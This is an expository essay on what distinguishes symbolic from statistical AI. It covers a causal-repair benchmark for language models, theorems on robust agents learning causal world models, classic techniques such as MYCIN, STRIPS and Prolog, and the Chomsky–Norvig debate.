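The most informative recent test requires models to collect the evidence themselves. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates systems such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards, each run by a hidden structural causal model. In each system, something has gone wrong and output has dropped. The model being tested can take measurements, change any of about 25 controls, and analyse the results in Python. After at most 15 experiments, it has to recommend a fix and explain the cause. It passes if the fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement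 and the explanation is mostly right.

Reciting facts about greenhouses doesn't help a model pass, because Chen and colleagues assigned the causal role of each control at random. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models each passed in less than 4%.

In some of the systems, as in the kidney-stone data, a correlation points in the opposite direction from the causal effect. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix for these 56% of the time, and Opus 5.5 did 38% of the time. (Astra's figure comes from only six systems, with three runs of each.) The models did far worse when two independent causes each explained part of the problem, and none of the three fixed more than 6% of those systems. When a model tested a fix that worked, it almost always recommended it, so the main difficulty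 was choosing what to try.

Strong models did much better when Chen and colleagues instead asked specific causal questions, such as what all the causes of a variable were or which treatment would help without harming a protected group. In the best set-up, Opus 5.5 got 94% of the main set right, compared with 49% on a similar set when it had to guess without data. The rankings also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at answering questions but hardly ever repaired a system, whereas GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but did worse than many smaller models on the questions.

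These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that statistical systems can't reason about causes. A system that only repeated its training text could not discover by experiment which of 25 randomly assigned controls caused a failure. But the models do this unreliably, and they had a programming language to help them analyze the data. Causal reasoning also seems to consist of several abilities that a system can have to different degrees, so it is an awkward criterion for sorting systems into two groups.

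### What a robust agent must have learned

There is also a theoretical argument that sufficiently capable agents must have learned something causal, however their developers built them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that must make a good decision, without further training, after someone changes its environment and tells it what changed. They proved that if the agent chooses optimally after every change in a large class, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its success. Slightly worse choices determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

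The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that carrying an umbrella gains the agent 9 points on a wet day and costs it 1 point on a dry day. If someone seeds the clouds, it rains with an unknown probability r. An observer who wants to know r tells the agent that someone will seed the clouds with probability q and otherwise make sure that the day is dry. The chance of rain is then qr, so carrying the umbrella gains, on average,

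9qr − (1 − qr) = 10qr − 1

The agent should carry the umbrella only if qr is more than 0.1. If the observer raises q gradually and the agent starts to carry the umbrella at q = 0.2, then r must be 0.5. The observer has learned P(rain | do(seed the clouds)) without looking at the sky. Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of step for the causes of the agent's success, then for the causes of those causes, until they have the whole diagram.

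The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must perform well under interventions on every relevant variable, and under random mixtures of them. Its decision must not affect the environment, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this condition. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments in which a cause has no effect on the agent's average success.

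Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that do affect their environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal can have many steps, such as reaching one place, acting there and then going somewhere else. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times. Before starting, it must commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If a competent robot's choice switches when k is around 70, the door must open on about 70% of pushes.

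For an agent that can achieve goals with up to n steps, and whose success rate is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in a probability P recovered in this way is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.075. The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals extend only to the immediate next step may reveal nothing about the environment, even if it is optimal.

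The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxed both assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) showed that an agent need only do well on average over a set of test goals, rather than on every one. If the agent sees only part of the environment, it must also remember enough of the past to distinguish situations that call for different predictions.

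The recovered model is only partly causal. It gives the probable results of the agent's actions, which puts it on Pearl's second rung, but Nayebi proved that even a perfect model of this kind generally doesn't determine the answers to counterfactual questions. The recovered model may also not show which of two simultaneous changes in the environment caused the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

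The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* raises two objections to the 2024 theorem. One is that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem is told about them. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this objection. Being told makes the task easier, so an agent that has to discover the changes still needs all the knowledge it would need if it were told about them.

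The other, more serious objection is that the theorem shows only that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, not that the agent contains such a model and consults it when deciding. Economists can likewise work out a utility function from a consistent person's bets without supposing that the person calculates with one. Richens and colleagues accept this point for their own theorem. They say it proves that a model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it for planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is itself still ambiguous, and that some people would say any policy for choosing actions implicitly contains one.

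The theorems also don't show that today's language models have causal models, because the theorems apply only to agents that are already robust or general enough. An agent that fixes 6% of systems with two causes doesn't qualify, at least in that setting. But the theorems don't depend on how the agent works, so they would apply equally to a logic program with hand-written causal rules and to a neural network trained only on rewards, if both performed well enough. If having a recoverable causal model made a system symbolic, every sufficiently robust agent would be symbolic, regardless of how it worked.

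## Which of these features do the classic symbolic techniques have?

People who argue that neural networks lack some feature of symbolic AI rarely check how many symbolic programs have it. The techniques to check are those everybody calls symbolic: fixed if-then rules, the expert system MYCIN, search, satisfiability solvers, semantic networks and frames, STRIPS planning, and theorem proving.

Variables also belong on the list of features, with discrete tokens, compositionality, productivity and causal content. A variable is a placeholder that can stand for any object. The single rule "If x is a parent of y, then x is older than y" covers every family. A system without variables needs a separate rule for each pair of parent and child.

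### Rules over a fixed list of statements

A feature such as productivity can belong to a notation, to a particular program or to the behaviour of the whole system, and it is easy to credit a program with a feature that only its notation has. Take, for example, Outlook's 58 spam patterns, which are about the simplest symbolic program there is. Their notation is productive, because a programmer who can join conditions with "and" can write endlessly many patterns, but the program itself is not, because its set of patterns is fixed. Its behaviour is productive only in the trivial sense that it accepts any new message and sorts it into one of two categories.

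Propositional logic shows how large the gap can be. Its smallest units, called atoms, are whole statements that are either true or false, such as "the body contains '$'". The words "and", "or" and "not" join atoms into formulas, and there is no longest formula, so the language is productive. But a rule base with n atoms can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations, because each atom has two possible values and every rule gives the same answer in situations that agree on all n atoms. If matching each Outlook pattern counts as one atom, the patterns can distinguish at most 2⁵⁸ (about 290 quadrillion) kinds of message, and longer rules can't raise that limit. With two atoms, there are four situations and only 16 different conditions to express, and every formula, however long, expresses one of them.

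Belle and Marcus use a similar count to show why purely logical systems struggle with images. Any black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels can be described with 256 atomic propositions, one per pixel. They say it would require 2^(16×16) propositions, but that is the number of images the 256 can distinguish. Their complaint still holds, because nobody could write rules by hand that pick out which of those images show a cat.

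A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, takes a propositional formula and either finds values for the atoms that make it true or establishes that there are none. Take the formula

(p or q) and (not p or q) and (not q or r)

If the solver sets q to false, the first bracket forces p to be true, and the second then forces q to be true, which is a contradiction. The solver goes back, sets q to true, and derives that r must also be true. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction as a new clause so that they don't run into it again, and they can handle some formulas with millions of atoms.

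A solver accepts any formula that fits in memory, so it is productive even though each formula covers finitely many situations. It has no variables in the sense of placeholders for objects. Engineers call p, q and r "variables", but each is an unknown truth value. Stating that no two of ten guests share any of ten seats therefore takes 450 clauses, one for each pair of guests and each seat.

### Search

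Heuristic search explores possible states, using a rule of thumb to decide where to look first. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the states are arrangements of the tiles, and a simple rule of thumb is to count the tiles out of place. The widely used A* algorithm adds this estimate of the remaining work to the number of moves made so far, and next explores the arrangement with the lowest total.

Game-tree search also has to allow for an opponent. Suppose a program can play move A or move B. After move A, the opponent can choose between replies that leave the program with a score of 3 or 9. After move B, the choice is between 5 and 6. A good opponent will pick the lower number, so A is worth 3, B is worth 5, and the program plays B. A chess program does this many moves deep and estimates the scores at the bottom of the tree.

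None of this needs variables or sentences. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) remark in *STRIPS* that a simple matrix or list is usually adequate to represent the state of a puzzle or game. A chess program can store the board as 64 numbers, one per square. This list is compositional in the way a map is, because the code for a rook means the same thing on every square, but none of its parts nest inside others. It can also represent only finitely many positions, although the search reaches many that nobody has seen.

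Search fits the criterion of causal content better. To evaluate a move, a chess program works out the resulting position, which answers a "what if I do this?" question. But the steps of a search need not be actions in a world. The Logic Theorist searched for proofs, and deriving one formula from another doesn't cause anything to happen.

### MYCIN's rules and numbers

MYCIN stores facts about a patient as triples, such as (SITE CULTURE-2 THROAT). Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule: if an organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. To identify an organism, MYCIN retrieves all the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checks their conditions. If it lacks the information to check a condition, it sets a new goal of finding that information and retrieves the rules for that goal. If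 no rule can supply the information, the program prompts the doctor for it.

Each condition in the *Bacteroides* rule contains the token CNTXT, which stands for whichever organism the program is considering. CNTXT is a real variable, but a restricted one, because a rule's author can't freely introduce several variables, as the rule about x and y does. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* also describes limits on nesting. "A and (B or C)" is allowed, but "A and (B or (C and D))" has to be split into two rules. Splitting rules this way means that the limits don't make anything impossible to express, but the grammar is not recursive like the one for "Ann knows that Bob knows that it's raining".

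MYCIN is nevertheless more productive than Outlook's patterns. The 1975 version had only 65 attributes, but the program adds a new entry for every culture, organism and drug that the doctor reports. One patient may have two cultures and another may have nine, and the same rules apply to all of them. The number of cases it can distinguish therefore has no fixed 2ⁿ limit.

The numbers attached to conclusions are certainty factors. If two rules support the same organism with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5, MYCIN combines them like this:

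CF = CF₁ + CF₂(1 − CF₁) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

The second rule closes half the gap between 0.6 and 1. The order of the rules makes no difference. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter about the project, points out that weak evidence adds up quickly under this formula. Ten rules at 0.1 give about 0.65.

MYCIN's developers first meant its certainty factors to be probabilities, but most of the numbers ended up also reflecting how harmful it would be to miss an infection. In burn patients, for example, the bacterium *Pseudomonas* gets extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. With a better definition, a certainty factor is a rescaled likelihood ratio, which measures how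 much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The trained spam filter uses the same kind of ratio for each word. MYCIN, the standard example of symbolic AI, therefore weighs evidence much as a statistical filter does, except that experts supplied most of its numbers.

The exact certainty factors had little effect on the recommended treatment. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every certainty factor to 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 and reran ten meningitis cases. The list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only one. This is partly because one drug often works against many organisms, but it also suggests that the conditions in the rules mattered more than the numbers.

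### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. Clancey, who had joined the MYCIN project in 1975, understood every word of this rule but could not see why it was correct. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, fills in the missing steps:

tetracycline given to a young child → the drug collects in growing bones → the teeth discolour → this is an undesirable change → don't give tetracycline

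MYCIN contains only the first and last steps of this chain. It gives the right advice in ordinary cases, but it cannot work out that a drug that does not collect in growing bones would avoid the problem, or that stained teeth might be acceptable if the treatment would save a child's life. Wallis and Shortliffe also describe a MYCIN rule that recommends combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a drug from another family, but does not include the fact that each makes the other more effective against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

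Clancey found four kinds of justification behind MYCIN's rules: causes, the identifying properties of a class, medical definitions, and everyday facts such as "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant." MYCIN's notation uses the same "if … then" form for all of them and has no way to label which kind a rule is. Even among the causal rules, some go from cause to effect and others from effect to cause. The program therefore can't use the causal knowledge in its rules as causal knowledge.

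Leaving the reasons out had some practical justification. The intermediate steps rarely change from one patient to the next, so a program can usually skip them. Clancey also found that doctors often could not explain rules they themselves followed. Reasoning through a full causal model can also be inefficient, because many of its steps are impossible to observe. Rules could still have expressed the reasons, since Jerry Wallis later used rules with certainty factors to represent causal chains and reasoned along them in both directions.

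The order of a rule's conditions can also depend on knowledge that the program doesn't record. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. In logic, "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", but MYCIN checks the age first to avoid asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade after labelling it, Clancey decided that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

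### Semantic networks and frames

A semantic network represents knowledge as labelled links between concepts. If an "is a" link connects "canary" to "bird", and a "has" link connects "bird" to "wings", a program can follow the links and conclude that canaries have wings. A frame collects such knowledge into a record with slots. A frame for a birthday party might have slots for the guest of honour, the food and the presents, with "cake" as the default food until someone specifies another.

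According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the MYCIN team tried a semantic network before settling on rules. By switching, they lost the explicit relations between concepts that a semantic network records. Clancey describes the finished rules as a network with unlabeled links, and notes that nothing in MYCIN states that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

But labels help only if they have a consistent meaning. "A canary is a bird" relates two classes, while "Tweety is a bird" puts an individual in a class. Early networks often used the same "is a" link for both. A program that doesn't distinguish them can infer "Tweety is a common species" from "Tweety is a canary" and "the canary is a common species". The network is compositional only if its designers specify what each link contributes.

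A frame's slots work somewhat like variables, since different values can fill the same slot. A plain semantic network has no equivalent, so it has trouble with a statement like "everyone who owns a dog feeds it", where "it" has to refer to the dog that each owner has. Some later networks added variables and nesting and became nearly as expressive as logic, so productivity depends on the version. Whether a network represents causes also depends on its design. A designer can add a link labelled "causes", but the label has no effect unless the program treats it differently from "is a", for instance when working out what happens if someone glues a barometer's needle in place.

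### STRIPS and the effects of actions

STRIPS was a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its world model is a set of logical statements, and each action has a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list to add. The action "go from x to y" requires the robot to be at x. It deletes "the robot is at x" and adds "the robot is at y". *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) gives the modern definition. If s is the current set of true statements and a is the action, the next state is

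s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

where "\" removes the deleted statements and "∪" puts in the new ones. To make a plan, STRIPS looks for a difference between the current state and the goal, finds an action that would reduce it, and treats that action's precondition as a new goal.

An earlier planner needed explicit statements of everything each action left unchanged, such as that a box stays put when the robot drives elsewhere. STRIPS instead assumes that anything not on an action's lists stays the same. Its variables make it productive, because the same few actions work for ten boxes or a thousand and combine into plans of any length, even though in the modern version a problem with a fixed set of boxes and places has finitely many states.

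STRIPS also has causal content, since each action specifies what would happen if the robot performed it. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, make the connection precise by treating each action as an intervention. They had to add time and decisions to the standard causal framework. In their example, a delivery robot has only encountered blue crates. A program that learns by watching it might conclude that crates have to be blue, whereas a causal model can show that the colour makes no difference.

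The barometer example shows that STRIPS only partly resembles Pearl's do-operator. Suppose the world model includes "if a storm is coming, the needle is low", and the action of gluing the needle in a high position deletes "the needle is low". In the 1970 design, STRIPS removes every clause that contains a deleted statement, so it also removes the rule about storms and no longer concludes from the high needle that the weather will be fine. The do-operator gets the same result by deleting the equation for the needle. But STRIPS would also remove "if the needle is low, the caretaker closes the windows", which the do-operator would keep, because gluing the needle doesn't change how the caretaker responds to it. Nilsson and Fikes accepted some unnecessary deletions in order to guarantee that the model stayed consistent.

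A STRIPS action also has only the side effects listed in its description. If a robot pushes a table and the action lists only the table's change of position, the model leaves the lamp on top where it was. Wilkins (1987), in *Using Causal Rules In Planning*, addressed this kind of problem in the SIPE planner by putting knowledge about causes into separate rules, so that each action's description could be much shorter and apply in more situations.

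### Theorem proving and Prolog

First-order logic adds variables and phrases like "for every x" to propositional logic. To prove a statement in it, many programs assume the opposite and look for a contradiction, a method called resolution. Suppose a program has to prove that Rex is a mammal from the facts "for every x, x is not a dog or x is a mammal" and "Rex is a dog". It assumes that Rex is not a mammal. Setting x to Rex in the first fact then gives "Rex is not a dog", which contradicts the second fact, so the assumption was false.

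Prolog uses a restricted form of this logic and works backwards from a question. Two rules are enough to define ancestors:

- x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of y.
- x is an ancestor of z if x is a parent of y and y is an ancestor of z.

Because the second rule is recursive, the two rules work for family trees of any depth. This is the kind of productivity that defenders of symbolic AI usually have in mind. But here too, the notation can have the feature when the program's behaviour doesn't. Reversing the two conditions in the second rule makes no logical difference, but Prolog tries conditions from left to right, so the program can call itself for ever if "y is an ancestor of z" comes first.

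Neither resolution nor Prolog has a built-in notion of cause. A programmer can write a theory of causes in first-order logic, as Green did for a robot's actions before STRIPS, but a resolution prover handles facts about actions in the same way as any other facts.

### The seven techniques compared

The entries below describe typical programs, and say so where the answer for a notation or a single problem is different.

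| Technique | Discrete tokens | Variables | Compositional representations | Productivity | Causal content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed if-then rules (Outlook's patterns) | Yes | No | Yes, but shallow | Only in the notation | No |
| MYCIN | Yes | Restricted | Yes, with limited nesting | Limited | Behind many rules, but unlabelled |
| Heuristic and game-tree search | Yes | Not needed | Often only a flat list | Depends on the problem | Only if the steps are actions |
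| SAT solvers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but not within one formula | No |
| Semantic networks and frames | Yes | Slots, in frames | Yes, if links have fixed meanings | Varies | Only if someone adds it |
| STRIPS planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, across problems | Yes, for listed effects |
| First-order theorem proving and Prolog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone adds it |

Discrete tokens are the only feature that all seven techniques clearly have, but the trained spam filter and language models have them too. The features that would exclude more of the statistical systems also exclude some of the symbolic techniques.

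### Symbolic AI at its best

A defender can reply that the criteria describe symbolic cognition at its best, not every tool in the tradition. This reply has some merit, because Newell and Simon's hypothesis was about universal machines and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about human thought, so a keyword filter without variables is not a counterexample to either. Belle and Marcus likewise base their case on structured reasoning, expert knowledge and guarantees of correctness, and nobody would expect Outlook's patterns to supply all three. STRIPS is the defender's best example, because it has all five features to a useful degree.

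Accepting this reply, however, means conceding that these features are not what makes a system symbolic. A SAT solver is symbolic but has no variables or causal content, so a neural network's lack of one of these features doesn't show which tradition it belongs to. Calling a system symbolic also doesn't guarantee that it has them. An engineer who needs to predict the effects of actions has to ask for a model of those effects, since an ordinary Prolog program may not contain one.

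A defender who gives this reply must also judge neural networks at their best. Comparing STRIPS with the recurrent networks that failed on "jump twice" in 2018 would be as unfair as comparing a current language model with Outlook's patterns.

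## What does calling a system "statistical" rule out?

The classic symbolic techniques turned out to have little in common beyond discrete tokens. "Statistical" sounds like a more precise word, but people use it for at least four properties:

- **Fitted to data:** the system's numbers or structure come from examples.
- **Representing uncertainty:** the system gives probabilities to different possibilities.
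- **Computing with continuous numbers:** its working parts can take any value in a range, such as 0.37.
- **Tracking mere association:** it captures only which things tend to occur together.

The trained spam filter has all four properties, which may be why they are easy to mistake for one. Outlook's keyword patterns have only the last, since "!!" suggests spam without proving it.

In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig distinguishes trained models from probabilistic ones. Newton's law of gravitation is a trained model because physicists estimate the constant G from experiments, but it gives an exact force, not a probability. A model can also be probabilistic without being trained, as when someone assigns a probability of 1/6 to each face of a fair die without rolling it. The two properties usually go together because a probabilistic model can have too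 many probabilities to fill in by hand. A model that predicts each word from the previous two, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needs a quadrillion of them.

### Learning rules from examples

Builders of expert systems had their own reasons to want programs that learn. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) explains that interviewing a specialist typically produced a few rules per day, while a complex task could require thousands. Quinlan's program ID3 instead learns a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a classification.

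Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for some activity and 5 unsuitable. ID3 first measures how uncertain the classification is. With p suitable and n unsuitable mornings, the uncertainty in bits is

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

which is 0.940 for 9 and 5. ID3 then checks how much each possible question would reduce this. All four overcast mornings were suitable, so they leave no uncertainty. The five sunny mornings split two to three and the five rainy ones three to two, which leaves 0.971 bits in each group. The average after asking about the outlook is therefore

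(5/14) × 0.971 + (4/14) × 0 + (5/14) × 0.971 = 0.694

This is a gain of 0.246 bits. Humidity would gain 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 asks about the outlook first and then repeats the procedure within each group. The finished tree amounts to three rules:

- If it is overcast, the morning is suitable.
- If it is sunny, the morning is suitable only if the humidity is normal.
- If it is raining, the morning is suitable only if there is no wind.

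ID3 derived these rules entirely from counts, but the tree contains no probabilities or continuous numbers. An expert could have written the same rules. Companies used ID3's descendants, and Westinghouse credited one with raising its revenue by more than ten million dollars a year.

ID3's trees have no variables, but inductive logic programming can learn rules that do. Suppose a program is given the facts that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cara, similar facts about other families, and some examples of who is and isn't a grandparent of whom. It searches for a rule that fits all the examples, and may find "x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z". This is an ordinary Prolog rule, and it works for families that were not in the data. A strict search of this kind works badly when some examples are wrong, but Belle and Marcus mention a 2018 Google DeepMind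 system that learns logical rules from noisy data with the help of neural networks.

### Probabilities over structures

Probabilistic grammars, like the one that matched a's with b's by choosing between its rules at random, also help with ambiguous sentences like "Ann saw the man with the telescope". Suppose 30% of verb phrases consist of a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, the other 70% have only a verb and a noun phrase, and 20% of noun phrases contain a prepositional phrase. If Ann has the telescope, the sentence uses the 30% rule. If the man has it, the sentence uses the 70% rule and the 20% rule, which have a combined probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The remaining rules are the same in both readings, so Ann is about twice as likely as the man to have the telescope.

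A probabilistic grammar still has discrete categories and recursive rules, and a linguist can set its probabilities by hand or estimate them from counts in a collection of analysed sentences. Norvig points out that a deterministic model is a probabilistic model whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Allowing probabilities therefore can't reduce what a model can express.

An expert can also build a Bayesian network without a dataset. A mechanic might estimate that a car's battery is flat on 2% of mornings and its tank is empty on 1%, independently, and that the car won't start in either case. The car fails to start on 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 2.98% of mornings, and on those mornings the probability of a flat battery is 0.02/0.0298, or about 67%. If the driver finds that the tank is empty, the probability of a flat battery drops back to 2%, because the empty tank explains the failure. The network represents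 uncertainty, but nobody fitted it to data. It also isn't limited to association, because its arrows run from causes to effects.

Probabilistic programs can go further and infer a structured concept from a few examples. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with number puzzles. Suppose someone draws four numbers at random from a hidden set of whole numbers up to 100, and gets 2, 8, 16 and 64. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit, and each is a rule that a short program can state. There are 50 even numbers in the range but only seven powers of two, so the draws favour the powers of two by

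(1/7)⁴ / (1/50)⁴ = (50/7)⁴ ≈ 2,600

Even if "even numbers" had seemed ten times more plausible beforehand, "powers of two" would now be about 260 times more probable. The numbers 2 and 8 alone would not have settled the question. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied the same kind of reasoning to handwriting. Their system represented each character as a small program that drew it stroke by stroke, and it could learn a new character from one example. Such systems learn from data and represent uncertainty, but the concepts they learn are symbolic in the most traditional sense.

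### A neural network that nobody trained

A neural network can lack every property on the list except continuous numbers. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates, at each point in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it works like this:

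1. Mark each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. For each position, select that position and all the earlier ones.
3. Average the selected marks, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr turns the marking step into a layer that works as a lookup table, and the selecting and averaging into an attention head, the part of a transformer that brings information from one position to another. It gives the marks and the running fraction separate dimensions in the network's working memory, and it does all of this without training.

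Lindner and colleagues built Tracr so that researchers could test interpretability methods on networks with known workings. They note that training could in principle have produced the same weights. If so, one cannot always tell from a network's finished weights whether they came from data or from a program.

Many networks have weights that come from both design and training. *Spec2Weights* (2026) credits Towell and Shavlik with compiling rules into a network's starting weights in 1994 and then training the network. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, did the reverse, adding hand-designed arithmetic circuits to two pretrained language models. The circuits made up less than 0.06% of the weights and required no training examples. The modified models answered 99.2% and 100% of six-digit arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 42% and 62% when the same models were instead trained on 12,800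 examples. Whether such a model is "fitted to data" therefore depends on which weights one means.

Language models can now write weights too. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra wrote the weights in a single reply, without running any code. One such network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights and played well. Two language models independently translated it into Python programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

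Handwritten digits were much harder. Astra's networks classified about 50% correctly, compared with 82% for a simple method that matches each image to the average image of each digit, and 97% for a trained network of the same design. The rules of a good Breakout strategy are easy to state, but nobody can easily state what makes a scribble a 9. Learning from data therefore makes a large practical difference on some tasks, but it doesn't separate neural networks from symbolic programs. (Astra itself learned from data, so one could argue that its networks did so indirectly.)

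The table compares the examples so far.

| System | Fitted to data | Represents uncertainty | Continuous numbers | Mere association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outlook's patterns | No | No | No | Yes |
| ID3's weather tree | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Learned grandparent rule | Yes | No | No | No, it is a definition |
| Probabilistic grammar | Usually | Yes | Yes | No, it gives sentences a structure |
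| Mechanic's Bayesian network | No | Yes | Yes | No, its arrows are causal |
| Number-puzzle program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it infers a rule |
| Tracr's counting network | No | No | Yes | No, it calculates exactly |

### Logic multiplied by belief

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, propose a definition in which logic and probability have separate jobs. They wanted to cover the many systems that combine neural networks with logic, and their paper shows how 26 of them fit. For a logical formula φ, such a system computes

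F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here ω is an interpretation, which assigns values such as "true" and "false" to the basic statements. In the simplest case, the logic function l is 1 if the interpretation makes the formula true and 0 if it doesn't. The belief function b gives the interpretation a weight, such as its probability. The measure m specifies how to add up the results. When there are finitely many interpretations, the integral is a sum.

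Their example is the formula "happy implies coffee or publication", which means that nobody is happy without having either a coffee or a publication. A neural network looks at a camera image from a mathematics department and estimates the probability of each basic statement. Suppose it gives 0.9 for "happy", 0.5 for "coffee" and 0.2 for "publication", and treats them as independent. There are eight interpretations:

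| Happy | Coffee | Publication | Logic | Belief | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| True | True | False | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| True | False | True | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| True | False | False | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| False | True | True | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| False | True | False | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| False | False | True | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| False | False | False | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

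The products add up to 0.64. A shortcut is to subtract the only case that breaks the rule, a happy person with neither a coffee nor a publication:

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64

This calculation uses logic and probability together, as two separate factors. Changing the formula affects only the logic column, while retraining the network affects only the belief column. Each factor can also be used to correct the other. If the rule is known to be true, the fourth row is impossible, and the probability that the person is happy falls from 0.9 to 0.54/0.64, or about 0.84.

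Ordinary logic and probability are both special cases. If every interpretation has a weight of 1, the sum is the number of interpretations that satisfy the formula, which is 7 here, and a SAT solver determines whether that number is above zero. If the formula is true in every interpretation, the logic column is all 1s and the sum depends only on the probabilities.

The belief function need not be neural, since the three probabilities could just as well come from a table of past observations or a colleague's guess. De Smet and De Raedt note that when the beliefs are probabilistic and don't come from a neural network, their definition describes an older field called statistical relational AI.

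Their framework also covers fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. If 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 are degrees of truth, one standard version of fuzzy logic gives the formula the value

min(1, 1 − 0.9 + min(1, 0.5 + 0.2)) = 0.8

The answer differs from 0.64 because it measures something else. Half a cup of coffee might make "coffee" half true even if we know exactly how much is in the cup. So a system can compute with numbers between 0 and 1 without representing uncertainty.

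The definition allows a neural network to compute the meanings of formulas as well as the beliefs, which makes it less useful for finding the symbolic part of a system. De Smet and De Raedt acknowledge that this reopens the question of what makes a system "really symbolic".

### Chomsky against Norvig

At a 2011 symposium at MIT, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Noam Chomsky about the turn towards probabilistic models that learn from huge amounts of data. Chomsky said that these models had some successes but many failures, and Norvig wrote his essay in reply. Chomsky and Norvig often meant different things by "statistical", though Maruyama's *Symbolic and Statistical Theories of Cognition* presents their dispute as an example of a fundamental tension between symbolic and statistical AI.

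Chomsky accepted some methods that use probability or learn from data. In Language Log's transcript *Keynote Panel*, he discusses how children might pick out words in continuous speech. In the 1950s he had assumed that a word ends where the next sound becomes hard to predict. Charles Yang later showed that this method mostly finds syllables in English, but works much better when each word is constrained to have one main stress. Chomsky approved of this work because it combined statistics with a fact about the structure of language.

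Chomsky's best argument was about bees. With enough video of bees swarming, a statistical model might predict the next swarm better than a bee scientist could. But bee scientists are not trying to predict swarms. They run experiments, such as getting bees to fly to an island to see whether they leave an odour trail. Chomsky called success at prediction alone "approximating unanalyzed data". His objection is to relying on associations found by observation, without experiments. It would apply just as much to a tree of discrete rules that ID3 had learned from the same videos.

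One of Chomsky's earlier objections concerned models that look back only a fixed number of words. In 1957 he pointed out that "I never, ever, ever fiddle around" is grammatical and "I never, ever, ever fiddles around" is not, however many times "ever" occurs. With enough repetitions, such a model can no longer use the subject to choose the verb form. Norvig agrees, but replies that the problem comes from the fixed limit rather than the use of probabilities, and that probabilistic grammars don't have it.

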